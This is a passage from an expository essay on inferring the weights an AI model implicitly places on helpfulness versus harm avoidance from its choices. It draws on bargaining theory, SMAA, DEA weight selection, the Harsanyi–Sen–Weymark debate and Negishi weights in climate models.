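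Suppose also that the two updates were for different products. The even trade would have moved one product from (40, 90) to (60, 70), which raises the result of multiplying its two scores from 3,600 to 4,200. The other trade, which gives up 5 points to gain 10, would have moved the second product from (80, 30) to (90, 25), which lowers the result from 2,400 to 2,250. The agent therefore accepts the even trade and refuses the other, as in the table above, while following the same rule in both cases.

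This agent values a point of helpfulness at 2.25 points of harm avoidance at (40, 90), 1.33 at B and 0.375 at (80, 30). These values are the harm avoidance score divided by the helpfulness score. Each decision gives some information about the local weights at its starting point, and these weights can differ between decisions. An observer who records only the changes in the scores will miss this, so the record should include the starting scores too.

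But curvature can't explain every conflict. Suppose the agent had considered both trades from the same starting point. Moving halfway toward the result of the even trade gives (+10, −10). If the agent favors balance, meaning that a midpoint is never worse than the worse of its two ends, that midpoint is at least as good as staying put. The trade it refused gives (+10, −5), which is better still, so the agent should have accepted it. No value function that favors balance and rises with both scores can therefore explain both choices.

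A curved function doesn't have to be smooth. It can consist of flat pieces, each with its own weight vector. Suppose an agent calculates an option's weighted gain over B at w = 0.3 and again at w = 0.6, and keeps the lower of the two figures:

| Scores | Gain over B at w = 0.3 | Gain over B at w = 0.6 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (60, 80) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A (20, 90) | −5 | −20 | −20 |
| C (80, 40) | −22 | −4 | −22 |
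| Before the even trade (40, 90) | 1 | −8 | −8 |
| After the even trade (60, 70) | −7 | −4 | −7 |
| Before the cheap trade (80, 30) | −29 | −8 | −29 |
| After the cheap trade (90, 25) | −29.5 | −4 | −29.5 |

The agent again chooses B, accepts the even trade and refuses the uneven one. It uses two weight vectors, and the principle that scores worse relative to B determines which vector is used to calculate the value.

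Che and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal point of a closed, convex set maximizes some function of this form. They build the function from the weight vectors used in their successive rounds of maximization. For C, these could be (1, 0) in the first round and (1, 1) in the second. An option's value is then the lower of two numbers, its gain over C in helpfulness and its gain over C in the two scores combined. C gets 0, the dominated policy D gets −10 and B gets −20, so C has the highest value of the three.

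They build their function around one chosen point, so an observer could build another for the next decision and never find a conflict. They compare it with Afriat's theorem, which constructs a function with flat pieces from a consumer's purchases, using the prices at each purchase as one of the weight vectors. Afriat's construction is a better model for testing several decisions because it can fail, since a single function has to explain every purchase.

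### One value function, applied to what?

Choices that fit a curved value function avoid waste only if the agent has good reason to value each decision's result separately. In the example with two products, the scores are (60, 70) and (80, 30), which average (70, 50). If the agent had applied the even trade to half of the first product's conversations and the more favorable trade to all of the second's, the average would have been (70, 52.5). If only the average matters, the agent has wasted 2.5 points of harm avoidance. If the products serve different people, a gain for one group may not make up for a loss to the other, and the average isn't the right measure.

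People make this kind of mistake with money, where only the total should matter. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) repeated an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which subjects made two decisions on the same sheet. In one, they could take a sure gain of £2.40 or a 25% chance of winning £10. In the other, they could take a sure loss of £7.50 or a 75% chance of losing £10. With real payments, 28% of subjects took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of winning £2.50 and a 75% chance of losing £7.50, which is 10 pence better either way.

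When Rabin and Weizsäcker offered the four combinations directly, none of the subjects in the laboratory chose the dominated one. In a survey with larger, hypothetical amounts, 6% chose it, compared with 66% when the decisions were separate. The subjects evidently preferred the better combination once they could see it. Their mistake when the decisions were separate was narrow bracketing, which means judging each decision as if it were the only one.

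Each separate choice would make sense for someone who avoids risk when winning and seeks it when losing. But Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that anyone who brackets narrowly and whose attitude to risk changes from one range of outcomes to another will choose a dominated combination in some pair of independent decisions. Such a person gives up more money to avoid a gamble in one range than in another, so they would have the same overall risk and more money if they avoided the same gamble in the other range instead.

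Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, offer a way to test how an agent brackets without assuming the shape of its value function. They gave subjects decisions with several parts, where only the total across the parts affected the payoff. A subject's choices fit narrow bracketing if one increasing utility function can explain the choice in each part taken separately. They fit broad bracketing if one such function can explain the totals, given all the totals the subject could have reached.

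In Ellis and Freeman's experiments with investments, payments to other people and a shopping task, 40–43% of subjects were consistent with narrow bracketing and 0–16% with broad bracketing. The remaining subjects may still follow a pattern, since small mistakes can make a subject fail a strict test. After Ellis and Freeman adjusted for how much each model rules out, narrow bracketing best described 74% of subjects.

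An observer who finds no global weights can run the same pair of tests. If one increasing function explains each decision separately but none explains the totals, the agent probably has stable values and applies them too narrowly. If no increasing function explains either, changing the shape of the value function won't help. The results depend on which decisions the observer groups together. Ellis and Freeman could assume that different decision problems didn't affect one another because they paid out only one of them, chosen at random. An observer can seldom assume this about a deployed assistant's decisions.

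### Priorities that shift with the evidence

The weights can also change for a good reason. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers a machine that acts for two people with different beliefs. Here the two scores are each person's expected utility, calculated from that person's own beliefs.

In his example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They could tell the robot to split the cake, which gives each of them 20. Or they could tell it to give the whole cake to whichever of them was right about the color. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second instruction.

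Suppose an observer sees the robot give Alice a whole red cake on one occasion and Bob a whole green cake on another. If r is the weight on Alice's utility, giving her everything is at least as good as splitting only if 30r ≥ 20, so r must be at least 2/3. By the same reasoning, giving Bob everything requires r to be at most 1/3. No fixed weight fits both decisions, yet Alice and Bob both prefer this policy to any fixed-weight policy that splits the cake.

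Critch proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal in this setting exactly when it multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the machine has since observed. This in effect settles a bet between Alice and Bob, because whoever assigned the higher probability to the observation gains weight relative to the other. With equal starting weights, a red cake changes the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's from 1:1 to 0.9:0.1, and a green cake changes it to 0.1:0.9.

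An observer who knows the beliefs can undo the change and test the starting weights. Let s be Alice's starting weight. Giving her the red cake requires

0.9s × 30 ≥ 0.9s × 20 + 0.1(1 − s) × 20,

which gives s ≥ 2/11, and giving Bob the green cake requires s ≤ 9/11. Every starting weight from about 0.18 to 0.82 fits both decisions, so the robot's policy is itself at a kink.

The dominance test needs the same correction. If the observer thinks both colors are equally likely, the robot's policy gives Alice and Bob an expected utility of 15 each, while splitting the cake would give them 20 each. The policy looks dominated because the observer has replaced two sets of beliefs with one, but it is still efficient by the beliefs Alice and Bob actually hold.

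This explanation works only if the two people have different beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that if they share the same beliefs, both weights are multiplied by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. Both papers also assume that each person knows what the other believes and that neither wants to revise their own beliefs in response. To explain the assistant's conflicting decisions this way, the observer would have to identify different beliefs behind helpfulness and harm avoidance, and an observation between the two decisions that those beliefs had predicted differently. That observation would have to shift weight toward harm avoidance if the cheap trade came later, and toward helpfulness if it came first.

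## How to pick one weight vector when a report needs a single number

Some uses of implicit weights require a single value. A developer may want to compare the assistant's weight on helpfulness with those of other assistants, or reuse it to train the next model. The choice of B shows only that the weight, if there is one, lies between 0.2 and 2/3, so someone has to pick a number from that range. The common rules for picking one give answers that span the whole range.

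### Averaging the two ends

The simplest rule is to report the midpoint, (0.2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.433. If the agent does have a weight, the midpoint is off by at most 0.233, and no other number has a smaller worst-case error.

Choosing the midpoint assumes that the error in w is what matters, but w depends on the units. When harm avoidance is scored from 0 to 1, B's range is 0.0025 to 0.0196, and its midpoint, 0.0111, converts to a weight of 0.528 in the original units. Rescaling helpfulness instead gives 0.311, and computing the midpoint directly in the original units gives 0.433. At 0.528 the agent should accept an even trade of harm avoidance for helpfulness, but at 0.433 it should refuse.

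The geometric mean of the two extreme weight ratios avoids this problem. For B it is √(0.25 × 2) = 0.707, which gives w = 0.707/1.707 = 0.414. A change of units multiplies both ratios by the same factor, so the result still converts back to 0.414. The geometric mean also limits relative error, since the true ratio must be within a factor of 2.83 of 0.707. An arithmetic mean would depend on which principle's weight is in the numerator. The ratio of helpfulness to harm avoidance averages 1.125, which gives w = 0.529, but the inverse ratio averages 2.25, which gives w = 0.308.

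The geometric mean fails when a range reaches the end of the scale. A's ratios run from 0 to 0.25, so the rule gives a weight of 0, which implies that anyone who chooses A doesn't care about helpfulness at all. The same happens to B if the tolerance is generous. If B's weighted sum may fall 10 points short of the best, its range runs from 0 to 0.833, and the geometric mean drops from 0.414 to 0, while the midpoint only moves to 0.417.

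With three principles, neither rule carries over directly. Each of the generalist's weights runs from 0.2 to 0.4, so the three midpoints are 0.3 each and add up to 0.9 instead of 1. The geometric mean of the supporting set's corners can even give weights that don't support the choice. For example, the even mix of the generalist and the first specialist has a supporting set with two corners, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1, is about (0.414, 0.293, 0.293), and at those weights the specialist beats the mix. The ordinary average of the corners, here (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), always supports the choice because supporting sets are convex, but it depends on the units.

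### Averaging over the whole supporting set

*SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) introduced stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis (SMAA), a method for groups of decision makers who can't or won't state their weights. SMAA finds the weights that would make each option the preferred one. It then gives each option an acceptability index, which measures how much of the weight space those weights occupy, and a central weight vector, which represents the typical weights among them.

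The acceptability index and the central weight both require a probability density f(w) over the possible weights. The index is the integral of f(w) over the supporting set, and the central weight is the average of w over the same set, weighted by f. If all weights from 0 to 1 are equally likely, B's index is 2/3 − 0.2 = 46.7% and its central weight is 0.433, the midpoint of its supporting set. With more principles, the central weight vector is the center of gravity of the supporting set.

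Later versions of the method also calculate how often an option comes second, third and so on. For the three policies, with equally likely weights, the shares are:

| Policy | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.0% | 25.5% | 54.5% |
| B | 46.7% | 53.3% | 0% |
| C | 33.3% | 21.2% | 45.5% |

B is never last, which its range of supporting weights alone doesn't show.

*Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) describes the central weight vector as the preferences of a typical decision maker who ranks the option first. This description makes sense for a population. If a thousand users had weights spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 467 of them would choose B, and the average weight among those who chose B would be about 0.433. For a single agent, f(w) is only the observer's guess about that agent.

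*Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2023) points out that analysts generally give all compatible weights the same probability, which is not necessarily right. Suppose instead that the density rises linearly from zero at w = 0 to a peak at w = 0.5, then falls linearly to zero at w = 1. B's acceptability index rises from 46.7% to 69.8%, while its central weight moves only to 0.454. The index is more sensitive to the assumed distribution here, but a change of units can move both, because weights that are equally likely on one scale aren't equally likely on another.

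Arcidiacono and colleagues propose to infer the probabilities from the decision maker's comparisons between options, including hesitant ones such as "I tend to prefer a to b". Their method finds a reference weight vector that fits the comparisons, then gives less probability to weight vectors further from it. This is an improvement if the observer has such comparisons, but the choice of B alone gives little to infer the probabilities from.

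SMAA also reports a confidence factor, the probability that an option comes first at its own central weight when the scores are uncertain. At B's central weight, w = 0.433, B leads A by 11.7 points and C by 14, so errors of up to 2 points in each score can't move B out of first place, and its confidence factor is 100%. This means the scores are accurate enough to put B first at that weight, but it doesn't make 0.433 any more likely to be the agent's weight.

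### The Nash bargaining rule

John Nash proposed his bargaining rule for two people who must agree on an outcome and who each get some fallback result if they don't. The rule selects the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over the fallback. Applied to two principles, it maximizes

(helpfulness − fallback helpfulness) × (harm avoidance − fallback harm avoidance).

With a fallback of (0, 0), this is the rule of the agent in the previous section that multiplied its two scores and chose B. A 1% rise in one score roughly offsets a 1% fall in the other, which is why that agent valued a point of helpfulness at 80/60 = 4/3 points of harm avoidance at B. The corresponding weight is w = 4/7, or 0.571. In general, the rule gives

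w/(1 − w) = gain in harm avoidance / gain in helpfulness.

This weight always supports the point that the rule selects. The score combinations whose product is at least B's 4,800 form a convex region with a smooth, curved edge. That region touches the triangle of achievable scores only at B, so some straight line through B separates the two. Because B is a corner of the triangle, many lines through it have the whole triangle on one side. Because the curve is smooth, only its tangent at B also has the whole curved region on the other side, so only one weight is possible.

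The answer doesn't depend on the units, as long as the fallback is converted along with the scores. The method also extends to any number of principles, with each weight proportional to 1 divided by the gain on that principle. But the weight depends heavily on the fallback. If the fallback is (20, 40), the worst score on each principle among the three policies, B gains 40 points on both and the weight is 0.5. With a fallback of (20, 70) the weight would be 0.2, and with (40, 40) it would be 2/3. An analyst who is free to choose the fallback can therefore get any weight in B's range.

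With some fallbacks, B is not the Nash choice. For a fallback of (50, 40), the formula gives a ratio of 40/10 = 4, which is outside B's range because the Nash choice is the mixture of B and C that scores (65, 70). So the rule is reasonable if B is the Nash choice relative to a real fallback, such as the policy the developers would return to if they withdrew the assistant. Even then, the number depends on the assumption that equal percentage changes in the two gains matter equally, which the choice of B doesn't show.

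### Weights in a geometric average

The product in the Nash rule treats the two principles symmetrically. A more general rule maximizes a weighted geometric average,

helpfulness^ψ × harm avoidance^(1 − ψ),

where ψ is a number from 0 to 1. With a fallback of (0, 0), the Nash rule is the case ψ = 1/2.

Every Pareto-optimal point with positive scores maximizes such an average for some ψ, and at a corner there is again a whole range of them. This may seem to contradict the previous subsection, where a product gave a single weight at B. To see why it doesn't, take any ordinary weight w that supports B. The geometric average has its maximum at B when

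ψ/(1 − ψ) = (60/80) × w/(1 − w).

At w = 0.2 this gives ψ = 0.158, and at w = 2/3 it gives ψ = 0.6. Every ψ between those values leads the agent to choose B, and each corresponds to a different w. The Nash rule gives a unique w because it fixes ψ at 1/2 in advance. An observer who has seen only that choice doesn't know ψ, so switching to a geometric average replaces one unknown weight with another.

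Geometric averages do help on the straight edges. At w = 0.2, the weighted sum is the same for A, B and every mixture of the two, so it can't explain why an agent would choose a particular mixture. With a geometric average, the best point moves steadily from A to B as ψ rises from 0.053 to 0.158, and the even mix (40, 85) is the unique best point at about ψ = 0.105. The best point stays at B until ψ reaches 0.6, then moves along the other edge and reaches C at ψ = 0.8.

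### How efficiency analysts choose

Data envelopment analysis, the method for comparing organizations described earlier, needs a single weight vector because it uses the weights to set prices and rank organizations. González-Pérez, López-González and Mendaña-Cuervo (2011), in *Choosing weights of extreme efficient DMUs in DEA*, observe that many researchers ignore the problem of choosing among weight vectors and keep the first solution the software finds. For B, the weight could be 0.2 or 2/3, depending on the solver's basis.

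Cooper, Sirvent and Ruiz (2007), in *Choosing weights from alternative optimal solutions of dual multiplier models in DEA*, proposed picking the supporting line or plane that contains the most extreme efficient points. The resulting weights describe a tradeoff that other efficient organizations face too. At B this rule produces a tie, because the line at w = 0.2 contains A and B and the line at w = 2/3 contains B and C. Aigner and Asmild (2023), in *Identifying the most important set of weights when modelling bad outputs*, adapted the rule to production with harmful by-products, tried it on British dairy farms, and added a way to break such ties. Either weight is still a poor summary of the choice of B, because it scores B no higher than another point on the same line. At w = 0.2, for example, A and B score the same.

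González-Pérez and colleagues compared this rule with a nearly opposite one, which chooses the weights that most separate an organization from its closest efficient rivals. A simple version for B maximizes its lead over the better of A and C. B leads A by 50w − 10 and C by 40 − 60w. The two leads are equal at w = 5/11, or 0.455, where both are 12.7 points. The result depends on how the observer lists the rivals. If the list includes a mixture of 90% B and 10% A, B's lead over that mixture is only 5w − 1, and the best weight moves to 0.631. This happens even though the mixture adds no new option and leaves B's supporting set unchanged.

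Using data from Spanish banks, González-Pérez and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the weights from these two rules and a third, standard model. So the choice of rule can matter in real data as well as in small examples.

Another set of conventions comes from cross-efficiency, in which each organization is also judged by its peers' weights. Doyle and Green (1994), in *Efficiency and cross-efficiency in DEA*, developed "benevolent" and "aggressive" versions. From the weights that are equally good for the organization itself, the benevolent version picks those that make its peers look best, and the aggressive version picks those that make them look worst. If we measure A's and C's weighted sums as percentages of B's, they average 82.5% at w = 2/3 and 81.6% at w = 0.2, so the benevolent weight is 2/3 and the aggressive weight is 0.2. The two versions choose opposite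 ends of the range because of a difference of less than one percentage point in that average. The rule may be useful for ranking organizations, but it has nothing to do with how the assistant compares its principles.

### What to put in the report

The rules disagree enough to change what a reader would expect from the agent. The last column shows whether an agent with each weight would accept the even trade from the previous section, which gains 20 points of helpfulness and loses 20 points of harm avoidance:

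| Rule | Weight for B | Even trade |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 0.414 | refuse |
| Midpoint, or center with equally likely weights | 0.433 | refuse |
| Largest lead over A and C | 0.455 | refuse |
| Nash, fallback (20, 40) | 0.5 | indifferent |
| Nash, fallback (0, 0) | 0.571 | accept |
| Line with the most efficient points | 0.2 or 0.667 | refuse or accept |
| Aggressive / benevolent | 0.2 / 0.667 | refuse / accept |

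A single number can also change when the agent has not. Suppose the developers add a new policy that scores (70, 74), and the assistant keeps using B. B now beats its rivals only when w is between 0.2 and 0.375, so the midpoint falls from 0.433 to 0.288. An agent with a constant weight of 0.3 would have chosen B both times, but someone who compared the two figures might conclude that the assistant had come to care much less about helpfulness. The midpoint fell because the second choice rules out more weights. The number can also stay the same when the agent changes. With the original menu, an agent whose weight rose from 0.3 to 0.6 would still choose B, and the midpoint would still be 0.433.

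The range should therefore come first, with the units of the scores, the rivals that set its two ends and the tolerance. If a single number follows, the report should name the rule behind it and any extra input, such as a fallback or a probability distribution. For the assistant, an entry could read:

B is optimal among A, B, C and their mixtures when the weight on helpfulness is between 0.20 and 0.67, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 100. At these weights, a point of helpfulness counts for 0.25 to 2 points of harm avoidance. If we allow B's weighted score to fall up to 2 points short of the best, the range widens to 0.16–0.70. When a report needs a single weight, we use 0.41 by convention, not as an estimate, because it corresponds to the geometric mean of the ratios 0.25 and 2.

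The geometric mean is a sensible default for two principles when neither end of the range is 0 or 1, because it needs no fallback and doesn't change with the units. With three or more principles, the center of the supporting set is easier to defend, as long as the report states the units.

If the number will feed into another decision, it's better to try that decision at both ends of the range first. Arcidiacono and colleagues describe a method called robust ordinal regression that works this way. In this method, one option is "necessarily" preferred to another if it is at least as good at every compatible weight, and "possibly" preferred if this holds for at least one. A trade that gains 10 points of helpfulness and loses 2 of harm avoidance is worth accepting at both w = 0.2 and w = 2/3, and therefore at every weight in between, so the developer can use any number in the range. The even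 trade is worth accepting at w = 2/3 but not at w = 0.2, so the answer would depend on the rule used to pick the number.

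## Whether a supporting weight describes anything in the agent

Reporting 0.41 by convention avoids the harder question of whether the assistant has any weight that 0.41 could approximate. On a realist reading, the weights that support a choice measure how much each principle matters to the agent. On an as-if reading, they only redescribe the choice as one that somebody with those weights would have made.

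The realist case is easiest to see on a smooth front, where there is only one weight to interpret. An assistant that chooses (60, 80) on the quarter disc seems to regard the rate there, 0.75 points of harm avoidance per point of helpfulness, as fair. The same inference works for people. Suppose Alice and Bob settle on an outcome where Alice could gain one more point of utility only if Bob lost three. They could have moved in either direction and didn't, so they seem to count a point for Alice as much as three points for Bob.

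But the ratio of 3 to 1 also measures the rate at which Bob must lose for Alice to gain more, and that rate depends only on the available outcomes. If Alice and Bob had reached the same outcome by drawing lots, the calculation would give the same weights. The realist therefore needs a further premise, that they chose this outcome because of the rate. One choice can't establish this, because agents who ignore the rate can make the same choice.

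### Four agents that choose B

Suppose four agents choose from A, B, C and their mixtures. Two maximize a weighted sum, one with w = 0.4 and the other with w = 0.6. The third picks the most helpful policy with harm avoidance of at least 80. The fourth maximizes the product of the two scores, which is the Nash rule with a fallback of (0, 0). All four choose B, so an observer would give each of them the same range of weights, from 0.2 to 2/3.

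Changing the menu separates them:

| Agent | Original menu | (80, 60) added | (80, 76) added | B withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.4 | B | B | (80, 76) | A |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.6 | B | (80, 60) | (80, 76) | C |
| Harm avoidance at least 80, then helpfulness | B | B | (62.9, 80) | (32, 80) |
| Nash product from (0, 0) | B | (70, 70) | (80, 76) | (64, 53.3) |

Adding (80, 60) makes C irrelevant, since the new option is as helpful as C and avoids more harm. Moving from B to the new option gives up one point of harm avoidance for each point of helpfulness gained, so the agent with w = 0.6 moves and the agent with w = 0.4 stays. The Nash agent goes halfway, to (70, 70), where the product of the scores is 4,900, compared with 4,800 at either end. The agent with the minimum requirement stays at B, so this test doesn't distinguish it from the agent with w = 0.4.

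The Nash agent's move doesn't refute the realist by itself either. At w = 0.5, B, (80, 60) and every mixture of the two are equally good, and w = 0.5 also supports B on the original menu, so a realist could say that the agent has a weight of 0.5 and breaks ties evenly. But if B is withdrawn from the original menu, the same agent mixes A and C to reach (64, 53.3), which only w = 5/11 supports. No single weight supports the agent's choices from both changed menus.

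Adding (80, 76) to the menu distinguishes the agent with the minimum requirement from agents whose weights support B. The new option has 20 more points of helpfulness than B and 4 fewer points of harm avoidance, so it gives up 0.2 points of harm avoidance per point of helpfulness. Every weight that supports B on the original menu values a point of helpfulness at 0.25 points of harm avoidance or more, so any agent with such a weight would choose the new option over B. The agent with the minimum requirement instead mixes the new option with just enough of A to keep average harm avoidance at 80. This choice is efficient and has a supporting weight of about 0.19, but that weight doesn't support B on the original menu.

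For this agent, the supporting weights depend on how much it has to give up to meet its requirement. That amount changes with the menu, so the weights change too, even though the requirement stays at 80. Somebody who read the weights as the agent's values would conclude that it had started to care less about helpfulness when the developers added a better option.

### What the tests settle

If one weight fits an agent's choices from many menus, including menus on which other procedures would have produced different choices, we can use it to predict new choices as well as to redescribe the old ones. For example, someone who knows that w = 0.4 fits all four choices in the first row of the table can predict that the agent would refuse an even trade of harm avoidance for helpfulness, which they couldn't predict from the choice of B alone.

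Such a record still doesn't show how the agent makes its choices. Yudkowsky's hospital administrator can spend consistently at a price per life that he has never considered. An agent could also have learned a separate response to each kind of menu, and those responses could happen to fit a single weight. The weight would then summarize the agent's habits accurately without helping to produce them, and it might not predict the agent's choices on a new kind of menu.

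The tests also can't show that an agent adds. An agent could instead use average scores and multiply 2^(0.4 × helpfulness) by 2^(0.6 × harm avoidance). It would make the same choice from every possible menu as the agent with w = 0.4, because the product rises exactly when the weighted sum does. If there is a fact about whether the agent "really" adds or multiplies, it is a fact about the agent's internal workings.

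An agent with strict priorities doesn't weigh principles, but its choices still have supporting weights because every such choice is an extreme point. Bachtler proves this by supposing that harm avoidance comes first, helpfulness comes second, and the agent's choice is a mixture of other options. None of those options can score higher than the choice on harm avoidance, so all of them must match it, or their average would be lower. Given that match, none can score higher on helpfulness, so they must all match it there too, by the same reasoning. The options in the mixture therefore have the same scores as the choice, which makes the choice an extreme point.

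On the original menu, this agent picks A, which any w up to 0.2 supports. If the developers add (80, 89.9), the agent still picks A, giving up 60 points of helpfulness for 0.1 points of harm avoidance. The weight on helpfulness can now be at most about 0.0017. Adding options with the same helpfulness but harm avoidance closer to A's would lower the limit further. Each of these menus has a range of positive weights that support A, but no positive weight supports A on all of them, and a weight of zero can't explain why the agent cares about helpfulness when options tie on harm avoidance.

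### Sen and Weymark against Harsanyi

Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether weights of this kind mean anything, mostly in connection with a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person's ranking of lotteries and an overall moral ranking of the same lotteries all satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. It also assumes that the moral ranking respects the Pareto principle (if a lottery is at least as good for everyone, it is at least as good overall). It follows that overall value is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

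In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain the proof with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least. Ann's utility for an apple is the number *a* such that a certain apple is as good for her as a gamble that gives her a banana with probability *a* and a coconut otherwise. Bob's utility for a strawberry, *s*, is defined the same way. Overall value runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas.

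Now compare two coin flips. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both, so by the Pareto principle the two flips are equally good. Since two coconuts count as 0, the value of an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob must equal the value of Ann's apple alone plus the value of Bob's strawberry alone. That sum is

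Ann's weight × *a* + Bob's weight × *s*,

where Ann's weight is the overall value of giving her a banana and Bob a coconut, and Bob's weight is the value of the reverse.

Harsanyi took this as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being. Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but not this interpretation, because the utilities in the theorem are numbers that describe how people rank lotteries. In his words, "There is no independent concept of individual utilities" whose sum the theorem shows to be social welfare.

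Harsanyi's conclusion can hold even when utilitarianism is false, as a calculation by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk shows. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5, compared with about 3.2 if one has 10 units and the other has none. The equal outcome therefore has the larger sum of utilities, but total well-being is 10 in both, so utilitarianism ranks them equally.

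Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, separate this objection from a related one by John Weymark. Expected utility theory starts from rankings, and any increasing transformation of a utility function represents the same ranking of lotteries. But if we transform everyone's utilities, the overall formula generally stops being a sum. Weymark concluded that the sum has no significance, because the choice of utilities that produces it is "arbitrary". The same point applies to the assistant, as the example of the agent that multiplies powers of 2 shows.

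### Replies on Harsanyi's behalf

Harsanyi himself partly adopted an as-if reading. In a passage that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk quote, he argues that a rational and impartial person must act as if they compared different people's utilities numerically, even without enough facts to do so objectively. This is just as a rational person, in his view, must act as if they assigned probabilities to hypotheses.

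The most direct reply to Sen is to assume that utility rises in proportion to well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss a principle that the philosopher John Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, by which one lottery is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as high. Under that principle, the square-root example can't arise. But the principle also implies that an even-odds gamble between doubling your well-being and reducing it to zero is exactly as good for you as keeping what you have, which few people would accept at first sight. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers a proposal by Broome and Mathias Risse that draws on the theory of measurement. He concedes that they identify a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but doesn't think the proposal is enough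 on normative grounds.

Fleurbaey and Mongin start with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, measured independently of any lottery. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking must then follow a weighted sum of people's lottery-based utilities. Both sums must rank riskless outcomes the same way, and if people's well-being can vary independently enough, this is possible only when each person's utility is a linear function of their well-being. The square-root case fails because (5, 5) and (10, 0) tie on total well-being but not on the sum of utilities. Anyone else who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then maximize a weighted sum of well-being too, although not necessarily with equal weights.

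This answers Sen's critique if the utilitarian accepts the extension to lotteries. Someone will reject that extension if they think that well-being adds up across people but that each person may reasonably be cautious about gambling with their own. Fleurbaey and Mongin claim only to have dealt with Sen's critique, not to have established utilitarianism.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that there is less to dispute than either side supposed. Sen's objection requires well-being to be a definite quantity that utility might fail to match. Greaves doubts that the early utilitarians' word for well-being picked out any single quantity. People could agree on which of two lives was better without having settled what would make one difference in well-being twice as large as another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow an analogy from Greaves,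 in which one box is clearly bigger than another but "twice the size" could mean twice the side length, face area or volume. If well-being was unsettled in the same way, Harsanyi was entitled to use lotteries to settle how differences in it compare, and the remaining disagreement is about the meaning of a word.

There are other ways to set the scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe one from health economics, in which a state of health gets the value 1/n if n years in it are as good as one year in good health. Different methods can give different scales, and a weight that expresses importance on one scale may not do so on another.

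An observer of the assistant has one advantage over Harsanyi, because the evaluators produce their scores before anyone fits a weight. Still, a weight on the helpfulness score measures the importance of helpfulness only if equal differences in the score matter equally. One could follow Greaves and define "how much helpfulness matters to the agent" as whatever weight fits its choices. The weight would then measure importance by definition, but finding it would give no reason to expect anything of the agent beyond what its choices already gave reason to expect.

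### Negishi weights in climate models

In climate economics, a similar dispute affects policy advice. Some models of the economy and climate divide the world into regions, and economists use them to find the policy that maximizes the sum of regional welfare. These models usually assume that an extra dollar adds more to welfare in a poor region than in a rich one. Without further constraints, the best policy is then to move income from rich regions to poor ones until incomes are equal.

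*Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) describes how modelers keep their models from moving income between regions. They multiply each region's welfare by a weight equal to 1 divided by the welfare that an extra dollar adds there. An extra dollar then adds the same weighted welfare everywhere, so moving income would not raise the total.

Suppose two regions have equal populations and incomes of $50,000 and $5,000 per person, and welfare is the logarithm of income. An extra dollar adds 1/50,000 to welfare in the rich region and 1/5,000 in the poor one, so the weights are 10 to 1 in favor of the rich region. A planner who used these weights and could divide the $55,000 total freely would choose the existing division. With equal weights, the planner would choose $27,500 each.

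The weights are named after Takashi Negishi, who showed that a market equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities, with weights that depend on what people own to begin with. To find the equilibrium, one guesses the weights, checks how far each person is over or under budget, adjusts the weights and repeats. This procedure uses the weights only to find the outcome of trade, so using them doesn't require believing that the rich matter more.

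Stanton argues that the device becomes an ethical assumption when a model uses it to recommend a climate policy. She says the models treat welfare in richer regions as more valuable, and that most people who use the results don't know this because technical descriptions refer to equalizing "the shadow price of capital". She also finds the models inconsistent. When they compare the present with a richer future, they count an extra dollar as worth more in the poorer present, which favors saving money now over preventing damage later. They don't apply the same principle when they compare regions.

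Keller and colleagues, whom Stanton quotes, defended the weights. They acknowledged that moving capital to poorer regions would greatly improve welfare, but wrote that without the weights, underdevelopment would overshadow climate change. Alan Manne came closer to a realist reading, describing the weights as each region's "dollar voting rights" over the world's resources.

Stanton proposes four remedies. Modelers could keep the weights and explain their effect, drop them and let the model redistribute income, maximize money instead of welfare, or use models that don't maximize welfare at all. She suggests publishing, side by side, results with and without the weights.

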